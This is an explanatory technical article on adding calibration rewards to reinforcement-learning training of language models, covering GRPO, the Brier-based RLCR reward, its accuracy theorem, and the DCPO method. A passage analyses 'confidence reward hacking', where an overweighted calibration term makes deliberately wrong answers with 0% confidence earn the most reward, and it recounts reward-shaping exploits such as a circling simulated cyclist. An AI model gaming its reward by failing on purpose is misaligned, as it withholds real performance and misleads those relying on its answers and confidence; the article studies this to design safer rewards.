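# Calibration rewards in reinforcement learning: when they help or harm accuracy

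## What a calibration reward adds to correctness training

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does with a number, called a reward, and making well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers use it to improve how language models answer questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. The usual reward, called the correctness reward, is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It makes models more accurate, but they also tend to give very high confidence to wrong answers. A calibration reward is an extra term meant to fix this. It depends on how well the confidence the model writes next to an answer matches whether the answer was right. Researchers disagree about how the extra term affects accuracy, and published results include losses, no change and small gains.

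### How a model learns from right and wrong answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so its answers to the same question vary. Reinforcement learning uses this variation. For each question, the training program has the model answer several times, checks each final answer against the known one, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the text of the better attempts more probable and the text of the worse ones less probable.

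Most of the work on calibration rewards uses an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same question. If the attempts earn rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, attempt i gets the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

which researchers call the advantage. Take a group of eight attempts, two right and six wrong. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question teaches the model nothing. The division also has a side effect, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out: questions that the model nearly always or nearly never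 gets right have a small standard deviation, and so produce larger advantages. One right attempt in eight has an advantage of 2.65, against 1.0 when four are right.

In standard GRPO every token of an attempt shares that attempt's advantage. This matters once the model writes a confidence after its answer. Suppose that, of the six wrong attempts, three end with "95%" and three with "20%". All six have the same advantage, −0.58, and training discourages the modest number exactly as much as the boastful one. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) puts the defect in general terms: the reward depends only on correctness, so nothing in the objective pushes a confident error down. (The same reward gives an "I don't know" nothing, so a guess can only gain.)

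### Stated confidence and how to measure it

The stated confidence, c, is the model's written estimate of the probability that its answer is right. Researchers can also compute a confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens, or from how often repeated attempts agree. The written number is easier to obtain and for a user to read, and it can be well calibrated. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked several commercial chat models to write a probability beside each answer, without training them to do so. On trivia questions, GPT-4's written numbers differed from its actual accuracy by 0.024 on average, compared with 0.078 for a confidence estimated from the agreement of ten samples.

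Those figures are expected calibration errors (ECE). A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it marks 70% are right. To calculate ECE, answers are grouped by similar confidence, and the gaps between average confidence and accuracy in each group are averaged, with larger groups counting for more. An ECE of zero is perfect.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), averaged over all answers. Lower is better. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

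These measures can diverge widely. Suppose four models each answer ten questions and get six right. They have the same accuracy and differ only in the confidence they state.

| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% every time | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| B | 90% on the right answers, 10% on the wrong ones | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 |
| C | 100% every time | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
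| D | 99% on the right answers, 98% on the wrong ones | 0.40 | 0.38 | 1 |

Model A has the best ECE of the four, although its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. Tian and colleagues similarly warn in a footnote that a system that guesses at random between two options and always reports 50% confidence has a perfect ECE. Almost anyone would prefer model B, whose confidence is slightly too low when it is right and slightly too high when it is wrong. B has a perfect AUROC, but so does D, and a user who trusted D's 98% confidence would be wrong every time.

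The Brier score ranks these four sensibly because it mixes both qualities. Write p for the success probability, the true chance that the answer is right. The expected Brier score of an answer with stated confidence c is then

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the confidence c that the model states. The term (c − p)² is zero only when c = p, so the model gets the best expected score by stating its actual probability of being correct. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Model A, with p = 0.6 for every answer, gets exactly the minimum score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The Brier score is also practical for training because a program can compute it for a single answer, whereas ECE and AUROC are defined only for collections of answers.

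None of the three metrics measures accuracy, though. A model that gets all ten questions wrong and gives each answer 0% confidence has an ECE and a Brier score of 0.

### What correctness-only training does to confidence

The evidence that the correctness reward inflates confidence is fairly consistent, but the size of the effect depends on the measure of confidence and the questions used.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, on mathematics problems with GRPO and the correctness reward alone. Average confidence climbed from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training, and its variance shrank from 0.006 to about 0.001: the model ended up almost certain of nearly everything. They also tracked an overconfidence error, which is the ECE restricted to groups where confidence exceeds accuracy.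 It rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The restriction is there because plain ECE can fall for an uninteresting reason. If a model is overconfident and becomes more accurate, the gap narrows even though its confidence has not become any more sensible. That happened here, with accuracy up from 49.0% to 60.4% and ECE down from 0.311 to 0.248. (By the published formula the overconfidence error could not exceed the ECE, so the average presumably runs over the overconfident answers only.)

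The rise from 0.312 to 0.362 matches Ma and colleagues' results for confidence computed from token probabilities, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. For stated confidence, the overconfidence error instead fell from 0.426 to 0.363. But AUROC also dropped, from 0.609 to 0.532, which means stated confidence lost most of its already weak ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer picture of stated confidence. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of the needed paragraphs removed. Correctness-only training raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%. Afterwards ECE was 0.37, the Brier score was 0.37 and AUROC was 0.50. These scores match model C above, which is right 63% of the time and always writes 100%. On six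 datasets outside the training task, accuracy barely moved, from 53.3% to 53.9%, and ECE worsened from 0.40 to 0.46, which is again what constant certainty would produce. The researchers asked for confidence only at test time, so the certainty was a by-product of learning to answer.

Some of the overconfidence is present before correctness training begins. Damani's model, which came straight from pretraining with no earlier reinforcement learning, was right 39.7% of the time with an ECE of 0.53. That implies an average stated confidence near 93% if it was overconfident throughout. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three off-the-shelf models and found that fewer than 5% of responses carried a confidence below 0.5. Confidence was also concentrated at the high end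 among wrong answers. Correctness-only training of Qwen3-8B then changed the ECE from 0.344 to 0.315 on mathematics, where accuracy rose, and from 0.469 to 0.515 on general reasoning questions, where accuracy fell slightly. On these figures, the correctness reward adds a few points of confidence to a model that was already badly overconfident.

Ma and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the rise. The expected correctness reward on a question is the total probability that the model gives to right responses. It is highest when wrong responses have probability zero, and one way to achieve this is to put all the probability on a single right response. Ma and colleagues state that every optimum does this, but their own proof shows that any split of the probability among right responses gets the same reward. Still, nothing in the reward stops the probability from concentrating on one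 response, and *DeepSeekMath* reported a result compatible with that. Its reinforcement learning improved the majority vote over many samples but not the chance that at least one sample was right, so the training seems to have concentrated probability on answers the model could already produce. When that happens, confidence computed from token probabilities rises almost by definition. The link to stated confidence is looser, so the evidence that it rises has to come from measurements.

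### The added term

The remedy is to let the reward depend on the stated confidence. Write z for the outcome, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The general form is

R = z + k · S(c, z)

where S is the calibration term and the weight k sets how much it counts against the correctness reward. With k = 0 this is correctness-only training. The best-known version takes S to be the negative of the Brier score and sets k = 1, which gives R = z − (c − z)². Damani and colleagues call training with this reward RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

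*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes such rewards with two functions of the confidence c, f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one. Correctness-only training has f = 1 and g = 0 at every confidence. The Brier version has f(c) = 1 − k(1 − c)² and g(c) = −kc². At k = 1, a right answer receives 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.19 at 10%, while a wrong answer receives −0.81 at 90% and −0.01 at 10%. The pair notation is more general than the sum because it lets the bonus for being right vary freely with confidence.

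Suppose both right attempts in the earlier group of eight end with "95%". Under RLCR, the right attempts receive 0.9975 each, the three wrong attempts at 95% receive −0.9025, and the three wrong attempts at 20% receive −0.04. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of about +1.49, −1.08 and +0.09. As intended, the added term penalizes confident errors much more than hesitant ones. But the hesitant errors are now above the group's average, and because all tokens in an attempt share one advantage, this update makes those whole attempts slightly more likely, including their wrong answers. The two right attempts are still reinforced far more strongly. One cannot tell from the reward alone whether such effects cancel out over thousands of updates.

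### Why the standard theorem on extra rewards does not help

Adding a term to a reward to guide learning is an old practice called reward shaping, and a well-known risk is that the agent collects the added reward without completing the task. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe a 1998 case in which two researchers trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal. They rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and collected the reward on each approach.

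Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Their setting is a process that moves from state to state as the learner takes actions. Assign every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and for each move from s to s′ add the reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that shrinks later rewards. The theorem is that this addition leaves the set of best policies unchanged, a policy being a rule for choosing actions. For the cyclist, the potential would rise towards the goal. Each step forward then earns a bonus, each step back costs the same amount, and a full circle earns nothing.

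The proof is simplest when γ = 1. The sum of F along a path is then the last state's potential minus the first's, because each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once. If the last state's potential is zero, the sum is −Φ(first state), whatever the learner did in between. The total reward for every course of action from a given state therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best course of action does not change.

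The condition on the last state is the one that matters for calibration rewards. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) shows that shaping leaves an extra term in the return of a finite episode, γᴴΦ(s_H), where s_H is the state reached after H steps. Because that state depends on the policy, maximizing the shaped return is not the same as maximizing the original one. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) therefore requires that the extra term not depend on the learner's actions, and notes that the usual way to ensure this is to set the potential to zero at every terminal state.

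For a language model, the state is the question plus the text so far, an action is the next token, and the episode ends when the model has written its answer and its confidence. A calibration reward arrives at that last state and depends on the answer and confidence written there. Expressing it as a potential would mean giving different final texts different potentials, which the condition forbids. A potential that obeys the condition would add the same constant to every attempt at a question, and GRPO would remove that constant when it subtracts the group mean. Such a term would be harmless, but the model would learn nothing about confidence from it. A calibration reward works because it differs between attempts, so the 1999 guarantee cannot cover it.

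If the calibration term has too much weight, a model can maximise its reward by failing on purpose, which Tan and colleagues call confidence reward hacking. Suppose the Brier term has weight k = 4 and the model's best attempt at a question has a success probability of 0.5. An honest attempt with a stated confidence of 50% earns 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. The policy with the highest reward is therefore to fail deliberately. With k = 1, the same honest attempt earns 0.25 on average and beats the deliberate failure.

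In the converse half of the theorem, Ng and colleagues showed that any extra reward on transitions that lacks the potential form may lead to worse policies unless one assumes more about the problem. Question answering with a stated confidence has a lot of structure, so a calibration reward may still be safe there. Showing this takes a separate argument about the best achievable policy, such as the one Damani and colleagues give for the Brier term. Training may stop well short of that policy, so experiments have to settle whether the added term changes which answers the model learns to give.

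## The view that a bounded scoring term costs no accuracy

Damani and colleagues argue that RLCR avoids the trade-off between accuracy and calibration. They claim that when the correctness and calibration terms have equal weight, a model never gains by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, even though the calibration term might seem to encourage this, so the term comes "at no cost in accuracy". In the abstract on the conference website, they also describe the trained models as better calibrated "with no loss in accuracy" on both trained and untrained tasks, though the full paper's abstract has the milder phrase "maintaining strong accuracy". They support their argument with a short proof about the reward and a series of training runs.

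### Why the most probable answer still earns the most

Under the RLCR reward, R = z − (c − z)², a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² = 2c − c², and a wrong answer earns −c². At 100% confidence, a right answer therefore earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. At 0% confidence, both earn 0.

Now take an answer with success probability p. Its expected reward is

p(2c − c²) − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

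The last expression contains both parts of Theorem 1, the paper's main theoretical result. As with the Brier score alone, the term (c − p)² makes the true probability p the best confidence to state, whatever answer the model gives. When the model states that confidence, the term is zero and the expected reward is p², which increases with p. The best possible response is therefore the answer most likely to be right, stated with its true probability.

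Suppose a model is choosing between an answer with a 60% chance of being right and another with a 30% chance. If it gives the first answer with 60% confidence, it earns 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.36, the square of 0.6. If it gives the second with 30% confidence, it earns 0.51 when right and −0.09 when wrong, for an average of 0.09, the square of 0.3.

The Brier term on its own would favour the weaker answer. Its expected penalty is 0.21 for the 30% answer and 0.24 for the 60% answer, because an outcome closer to certain failure is easier to predict. But that difference is only 0.03 here, while the correctness reward favours the better answer by 0.30. The better answer also keeps a higher average reward despite some error in the model's stated confidence. It averages 0.11 if the model states 10% confidence and 0.20 if it states 100%, both more than the weaker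 answer can average at any confidence.

If a question has one fixed answer, any particular reply is already right or wrong, so strictly speaking its p is 1 or 0. Damani and colleagues note in a footnote that a predictor with limited information or computation can still be uncertain. On that reading, the theorem is about the best answer a model can pick with the information and computation it has. For example, many questions in their main experiment are missing a source paragraph, so a model can be uncertain even though the answer is fixed.

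### How large the correctness bonus must be

The proof in the paper's appendix covers more than the Brier score. Let S(c, z) be the penalty under any proper scoring rule and λ the bonus for a right answer, so that the reward is λz − S(c, z). Lemma 2 of the proof gives the exact condition under which a higher success probability never lowers the best achievable reward:

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p from 0 to 1

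The penalty for a right answer, minus the penalty for a wrong answer at the same confidence, must never exceed the correctness bonus. This difference is positive at low confidence, when a right answer is unexpected. At 10% confidence, for example, the Brier penalty is 0.81 for a right answer and 0.01 for a wrong one. A bonus of 1 exceeds the difference of 0.80, so the right answer still earns 0.20 more reward. The reward gap is the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer given at the same stated confidence, here 0.20, and Lemma 2 amounts to requiring that it never be negative.

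To see why this is the right condition, write W(p) for the expected reward of an answer with honest confidence:

W(p) = λp − pS(p, 1) − (1 − p)S(p, 0)

A small rise in p changes W in two ways. It makes the right outcome more likely, which changes W at the rate λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)]. It also moves the honest confidence, but this has no first-order effect: under a proper scoring rule the honest confidence is already the best one, and a function is flat at its maximum. The total rate of change is therefore

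W′(p) = λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)]

and W never falls as p rises exactly when the condition holds. (The last line of the printed proof omits λ and a minus sign, but the lemma as stated is correct.)

For the Brier score, the difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p. It reaches its maximum of 1 at p = 0, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. The spherical score, another proper rule that Damani and colleagues list, has the same maximum and passes with the same bonus. Any bounded proper rule passes with a large enough bonus, but boundedness alone does not make a reward safe. With a bonus of 1, a Brier term with a weight above 1 fails the test. The logarithmic score fails at every weight because its difference has no upper limit.

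Tan and colleagues confirm the result for RLCR and extend it to rewards whose correctness bonus varies with the stated confidence. In the rewards they consider safe, as confidence rises, the reward for a right answer never falls and the reward for a wrong answer never rises. The gap between the two is then smallest at the lowest confidence, so for a proper rule it is enough to check the gap there. RLCR just passes, because both rewards are 0 at 0% confidence. Tan and colleagues also consider models that state confidence in rounded numbers. Under mild assumptions, the best choice is then one of the two permitted values on either side of p. They find an early version of adding a constant correctness bonus to a proper score in a 1966 paper on probability measurement by Shuford, Albert and Massengill.

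### The HotpotQA experiment

Damani and colleagues ran their main test on their modified version of HotpotQA. They gave the model eight paragraphs with each question. These included both of the paragraphs needed to answer it for a third of the questions, one for another third and neither for the rest, so the model could answer some questions only by guessing or from memory. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 such questions, sampling 32 responses to each and making one pass through the data. A program marked an answer right only if it matched the reference exactly. They used GRPO for training, without the division by the standard deviation.

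The RLCR model generated its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence score. The comparison model, trained with the correctness reward alone, generated only reasoning and an answer.

On 1,000 test questions with both needed paragraphs present, RLCR answered 62.1% correctly with an ECE of 0.03, while the correctness-only model answered 63.0% correctly with an ECE of 0.37. The accuracy difference is nine questions. Testing on 1,000 questions gives each accuracy figure a 95% interval of about three points either way, and variation between training runs would add to that uncertainty. On 500 held-out questions with paragraphs removed, as in training, accuracy was 44.4% for RLCR and 46.0% for the correctness-only model, again well within the margin of error. ECE on those questions was 0.08 for RLCR and 0.54 for the correctness-only model.

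RLCR reached this ECE with confidences spread across the whole range, rather than by writing "62%" every time. Its AUROC on the 1,000 questions was 0.69.

Training a second model to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers are right gives RLCR a tougher baseline than the first model's own stated confidence. Accuracy stays at 63.0% because the second model is trained afterwards and does not change the answers. Damani and colleagues trained such a classifier from the same Qwen model and got an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66. On the trained task, then, a separate classifier provides most of RLCR's calibration without lowering accuracy, but it requires training and running two large models.

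RLCR looks better on six datasets not used in training, where its average accuracy was 56.2%, against 53.9% for the correctness-only model. RLCR's ECE was also lower, at 0.21 against 0.46. The classifier's ECE was not much worse than RLCR's, at 0.24, but its AUROC was lower, at 0.58 against RLCR's 0.68. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, a news article from the researchers' university, describes such results as "maintaining or improving accuracy".

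Almost all of the improvement in accuracy comes from two of the six datasets, both in mathematics. On GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, RLCR scored 86.3% and the correctness-only model 80.1%, a difference larger than the margins of error. On the harder MATH-500, the scores were 45.4% and 38.6%, with overlapping margins of error. The untrained model had scored 46.8% on MATH-500, so RLCR avoided most of the drop in accuracy seen with correctness-only training but did not improve on the untrained model. On the other four datasets, the two methods scored within two points of each other, with RLCR ahead on two and behind on two.

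The reward may not have caused even the mathematics gains, since the two models were also trained with different prompts and output formats. Damani and colleagues ruled out one explanation, that writing an analysis at test time helps the model answer. The RLCR model averaged 56.5% accuracy on the six datasets when told to skip the analysis, while the correctness-only model averaged 52.6% when told to write one. The difference therefore came from training, but the format could have contributed to it as well as the reward.

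Calibration did not improve on every dataset either. On CommonsenseQA, an easy multiple-choice test on which both models were right about 91% of the time, RLCR had an ECE of 0.30 and the correctness-only model 0.09. The correctness-only model always reports near-certainty, which happens to suit a test where it is nearly always right, while RLCR reported confidence far below its actual accuracy.

Good confidence estimates can also raise accuracy after training. The researchers sampled several answers to each question from the RLCR model and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence. The weighted vote was more accurate than a plain majority vote, averaged over HotpotQA and the six other datasets.

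### Mathematics and other models

For mathematics, Damani and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on 15,000 problems from the Big-Math collection. They kept only problems with numerical answers, because errors by the checking program can destabilise training. They then repeated the HotpotQA experiment with two other open models, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. In the table below, the first figure in each pair is for correctness-only training and the second is for RLCR. The mathematics figures are averages over three test sets.

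| Model and training data | Accuracy, trained task | ECE, trained task | Accuracy, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% / 62.1% | 0.37 / 0.03 | 53.9% / 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Big-Math | 72.9% / 72.7% | 0.26 / 0.10 | 52.5% / 50.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 61.7% / 61.3% | 0.38 / 0.09 | 50.8% / 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 62.7% / 61.8% | 0.36 / 0.23 | 65.5% / 65.6% |

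On the trained tasks, RLCR has lower accuracy in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 0.9 points. No single difference is strong evidence of a loss, and if the added term had no effect, all four would still fall in the same direction by chance one time in eight. The results are about as consistent with no loss as with a loss of half a point, but they are hard to reconcile with a loss of several points in this set-up. ECE fell in every case.

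The other datasets offer little evidence that RLCR generally improves accuracy on new tasks. Two of the four models did worse with it and one did equally well. The model trained on mathematics was also clearly less accurate with RLCR on one dataset, SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 questions about obscure facts. It answered 12.0% correctly with RLCR and 15.2% with correctness-only training, each with a margin of error of about one percentage point.

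The same research group later ran the comparison on different tasks. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about training models to give several answers at once, but it also reports results for Qwen3-8B trained to give single answers with each reward. On DDXPlus, a medical diagnosis dataset where several diagnoses can count as correct, accuracy was 55% with RLCR and 50% with correctness-only training. On a harder version of HotpotQA, in which every question lacked at least one needed paragraph, accuracy was 17% with RLCR and 19% without. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, it was 27% with RLCR and 29% without. RLCR reduced ECE from 0.34 to 0.02 on DDXPlus and from 0.48 to 0.13 on HotpotQA, but only from 0.56 to 0.53 on MBPP. RLCR again did not consistently reduce accuracy, but on MBPP accuracy was slightly lower and calibration improved little.

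### What the theorem leaves open

The MIT EECS article says the team proved that such a reward "guarantees models that are both accurate and well-calibrated", which is more than Theorem 1 shows. The theorem identifies the responses with the highest expected reward, but in the experiments, training sometimes failed to produce a model that gives those responses. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B had a Brier score of 0.28 on HotpotQA. A model with the same accuracy that stated 62% confidence in every answer would have scored 0.24, and so would have received a higher RLCR reward.

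The reward gap between a success and a failure shrinks as the stated confidence falls, which is one reason to expect trouble. Under RLCR the gap is (2c − c²) − (−c²) = 2c, while under correctness-only training it is always 1. If a model solves some type of problem 5% of the time and states 5% confidence, a success is therefore rewarded only 0.10 more than a failure. In the extreme case, where the model always fails and always states 0%, a tiny increase in p or c brings no first-order gain in the expected reward, 2pc − c². By Theorem 1, this policy has a lower expected reward than any honest policy with some chance of success, but training that improves by small steps gets no first-order signal to move away from it.

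Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, show how bad this kind of trap can be with a simpler reward: 1 for success, 0 for an error and an amount in between for a safe fallback. In one experiment, a small neural network could either navigate a maze to a goal or retreat to a safe square that was easy to reach. Every goal was reachable, so the best policy was to reach it every time and earn 1. But when the safe square earned 0.4, within a few updates GRPO had trained the network to retreat every time. Arora and colleagues prove that as a policy comes close to always producing one outcome, the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each parameter change, shrinks towards zero. Once the network nearly always retreats, the gradient is too small for it to learn to seek the goal again.

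Unlike the maze reward, RLCR gives no reward for giving up. Nothing like the maze result occurred in Damani's HotpotQA run, where the correctness and calibration rewards both rose smoothly during training. Damani and colleagues suggest that the two signals may reinforce each other, but Ma and colleagues argue that in an overconfident model the two gradients oppose each other. Theorem 1 doesn't resolve this disagreement because it doesn't involve gradients.

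The theorem also treats each question separately, as if a model could improve its answer to one without affecting the others. A real model has a single set of parameters and limited capacity. Averaged over many questions, the expected reward for honest responses is the average of p², which equals

(average p)² + variance of p

The average p is the model's accuracy. The variance of p is large when the model is very likely to be right on some questions and very likely to be wrong on others, so the reward is also higher for a model whose successes are predictable. Suppose a model can reach a success probability of either 50% on each of two questions, or 80% on one and 10% on the other. The first option is more accurate, at 50% against 45%, but with honest confidence it earns an average of 0.25 under RLCR, while the second earns 0.325. If those are the only options, the best policy under RLCR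 is the less accurate one. This does not contradict Theorem 1, since a higher p still earns more on any single question. Tan and colleagues briefly note that accuracy and calibration may have to be traded off when a model has limited representational capacity or is hard to optimise.

Limited capacity can also undermine the calibration half of the theorem. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) studied ordinary predictors that output a probability for a yes-or-no label. They point out that the predictor with the best proper score in a restricted family can be badly calibrated, even when the family contains a perfectly calibrated one. Their example is logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve, on data where the true probability is 0.5 in the middle and jumps to 0 on one side and 1 on the other. Always predicting 0.5 would be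 perfectly calibrated, but an S-curve scores better and gives the wrong probabilities along much of its length.

Błasiok and colleagues also prove that a predictor is close to calibrated if, and only if, no simple adjustment of its outputs, such as turning every 90% into 70%, would improve its score by much. They expect large neural networks to meet this condition after thorough training, since such an adjustment is easy for a network to learn. That gives some reason to think a language model can learn calibrated confidence without much spare capacity. But the condition doesn't cover how good the model's answers are, and the variance term may still reduce accuracy. A more capable model should have less need to give up one question for another, but Damani's four comparisons all used models of seven or eight billion parameters, so they cannot show whether any loss of accuracy shrinks with size.

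## The view that the two goals conflict in training and should be separated

Ma and colleagues argue that training an overconfident model with accuracy and calibration rewards together reduces accuracy, because the parameter changes that improve calibration conflict with those that improve accuracy. They propose DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), which keeps both rewards but applies each to a different part of the model's output. Other researchers separate the goals more fully, either by calibrating the model only after it has learned to answer or by having a second network estimate confidence.

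### The gradient conflict proposition

Proposition 4.2 in Ma and colleagues' paper is about a single question to which the model can give many responses, each with an outcome z and a stated confidence c. The average of z over all the responses the model might give is the success probability p, and the average of c is c̄. The model is overconfident on the question if c̄ is greater than p. The calibration goal is to minimise a loss ℓ that grows as c̄ and p move apart, such as (c̄ − p)².

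Each goal has its own gradient. If the inner product of the two gradients is positive, a small step towards one goal also helps the other. If it is negative, the step hurts the other. (Ma and colleagues use a form of inner product based on the Fisher information matrix, which measures a step by how far it shifts the model's response probabilities.)

The proof is short. The direction that raises accuracy makes each response more likely in proportion to z − p, so right responses gain and wrong ones lose. The direction that raises average confidence does the same with c − c̄, so confident responses gain and hesitant ones lose. The inner product of these directions is the covariance of z and c over the model's responses. Ma and colleagues assume that it is positive, meaning that the more confident responses are more often right. Calibrating an overconfident model requires lowering its confidence,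 which reverses the confidence direction and makes the inner product negative:

−(∂ℓ/∂c̄) · Cov(z, c) < 0

Here ∂ℓ/∂c̄ is the rate at which the loss grows with average confidence. This rate is positive when the model is overconfident. Intuitively, a model can lower its average confidence by giving confident responses less often, and if those are the responses that tend to be right, its accuracy falls too.

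The assumption about covariance is plausible, but there is little evidence for it in models trained on correctness alone. After such training, Ma's Qwen3-8B stated confidence with an overall AUROC barely above 0.5. On MATH-500 the AUROC was 0.475, so more confident answers were slightly less likely to be right than less confident ones. These figures compare answers to different questions, whereas the proof depends on the covariance among repeated answers to the same question. If a model states almost the same confidence every time, both that covariance and the resulting conflict must be close to zero.

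### What changes when the target can move

There is a more serious problem with the proof. Ma and colleagues differentiate the loss only with respect to c̄, which treats p, the target that confidence should match, as a constant. But p is the model's own accuracy, and it changes whenever the model's answers change. The full derivative has another term, which neither their main text nor their appendix works out. With that term included, the inner product for the squared loss is

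−2(c̄ − p) · [Cov(z, c) − Var(z)]

Because z is either 0 or 1, its variance is p(1 − p). The covariance is this variance times the difference between the average confidence of right responses and that of wrong ones. That difference is at most 1, so the covariance cannot exceed the variance. The two are equal only if every right response has 100% confidence and every wrong one has 0%, and such a model is not overconfident. For an overconfident model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, the bracket is negative, so the whole expression is positive and the two goals agree.

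Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly, and states 95% confidence when it is right and 85% when it is wrong. Its average confidence is 90%, 40 points above its accuracy. If training raises its accuracy to 60%, its average confidence rises to 91%, but the gap shrinks to 31 points. If its accuracy falls to 40%, its average confidence drops to 89% and the gap widens to 49 points. Giving fewer of the more confident, mostly right responses lowers accuracy much more than it lowers confidence, so calibration gets worse.

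Both the published calculation and this one assume that training can shift the probability of each response independently. In a real network, making one response more likely also changes the probabilities of others, so the inner product could have either sign.

The published result does hold when the target is fixed. In GRPO, the target is fixed if the training program scores each confidence against the group's average accuracy, which is the same for every attempt in the group. The earlier group of eight attempts, two right and six wrong, has an accuracy of 25%. If the score is the negative squared distance from 25%, every attempt at 95% confidence gets −0.49, whether right or wrong, and every attempt at 20% gets −0.0025. Applied to whole attempts, this score would favour the low-confidence wrong answers over the right ones, as Ma and colleagues predict.

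RLCR instead scores each confidence against that answer's own outcome. The right attempts then get −0.0025 and the wrong ones −0.47 on average, so the calibration term favours the right answers. More generally, at the same stated confidence c, the Brier term gives a right answer 2c − 1 more than a wrong one, so it supports the correctness reward when c is above 50% and works against it when c is below 50%. RLCR's calibration term can therefore conflict with accuracy, but only when the model states confidence below 50%, which an overconfident model rarely does.

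Arora and colleagues found signs of this conflict. In one of their RLCR runs, accuracy peaked around step 400 and then fell while the Brier score kept improving. On one dataset, one model wrote only the confidence values 0, 0.1 and 0.2, where the reward gap is at most 0.4. A four-billion-parameter model did not have this problem.

*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that two Qwen2.5-Math models improved stably in accuracy and calibration at once after a change to how the algorithm computes advantages. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the two goals conflict in every overconfident model. Ma and colleagues tracked the size of the gradients during training but not the angle between them, so their experiments do not directly test the sign of the inner product.

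### How DCPO separates the rewards

DCPO could work even if the proposition is wrong. Preventing the confidence reward from affecting the answer could help for other reasons, such as stopping training from making a wrong answer more likely just because the model expressed low confidence in it.

The model first writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then a confidence between 0 and 1. The answer block earns the usual correctness reward. The confidence block earns minus the distance between the stated confidence and a target:

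target = λ × (share of the group's answers that are right) + (1 − λ) × z

Ma and colleagues set λ to 0.5. The outcome z carries information about this answer, while the group's share is a less noisy measure of how often the model solves the question. A malformed output reduces the model's reward by a further 1.

GRPO then standardises the two sets of rewards separately, so each attempt has one advantage for its answer and another for its confidence. A mask applies the answer advantage only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the confidence advantage only to the confidence tokens.

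In the group of eight, the target is 0.625 for right answers and 0.125 for wrong ones. The table compares the resulting DCPO advantages with the single advantage each attempt has under RLCR.

| Attempt | RLCR, all tokens | DCPO, answer tokens | DCPO, confidence tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 95% | +1.49 | +1.73 | +0.28 |
| Wrong, 95% | −1.08 | −0.58 | −1.23 |
| Wrong, 20% | +0.09 | −0.58 | +1.04 |

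The hesitant wrong attempts show the difference best. DCPO strongly encourages the modest confidence and discourages the answer, whereas RLCR slightly encourages both.

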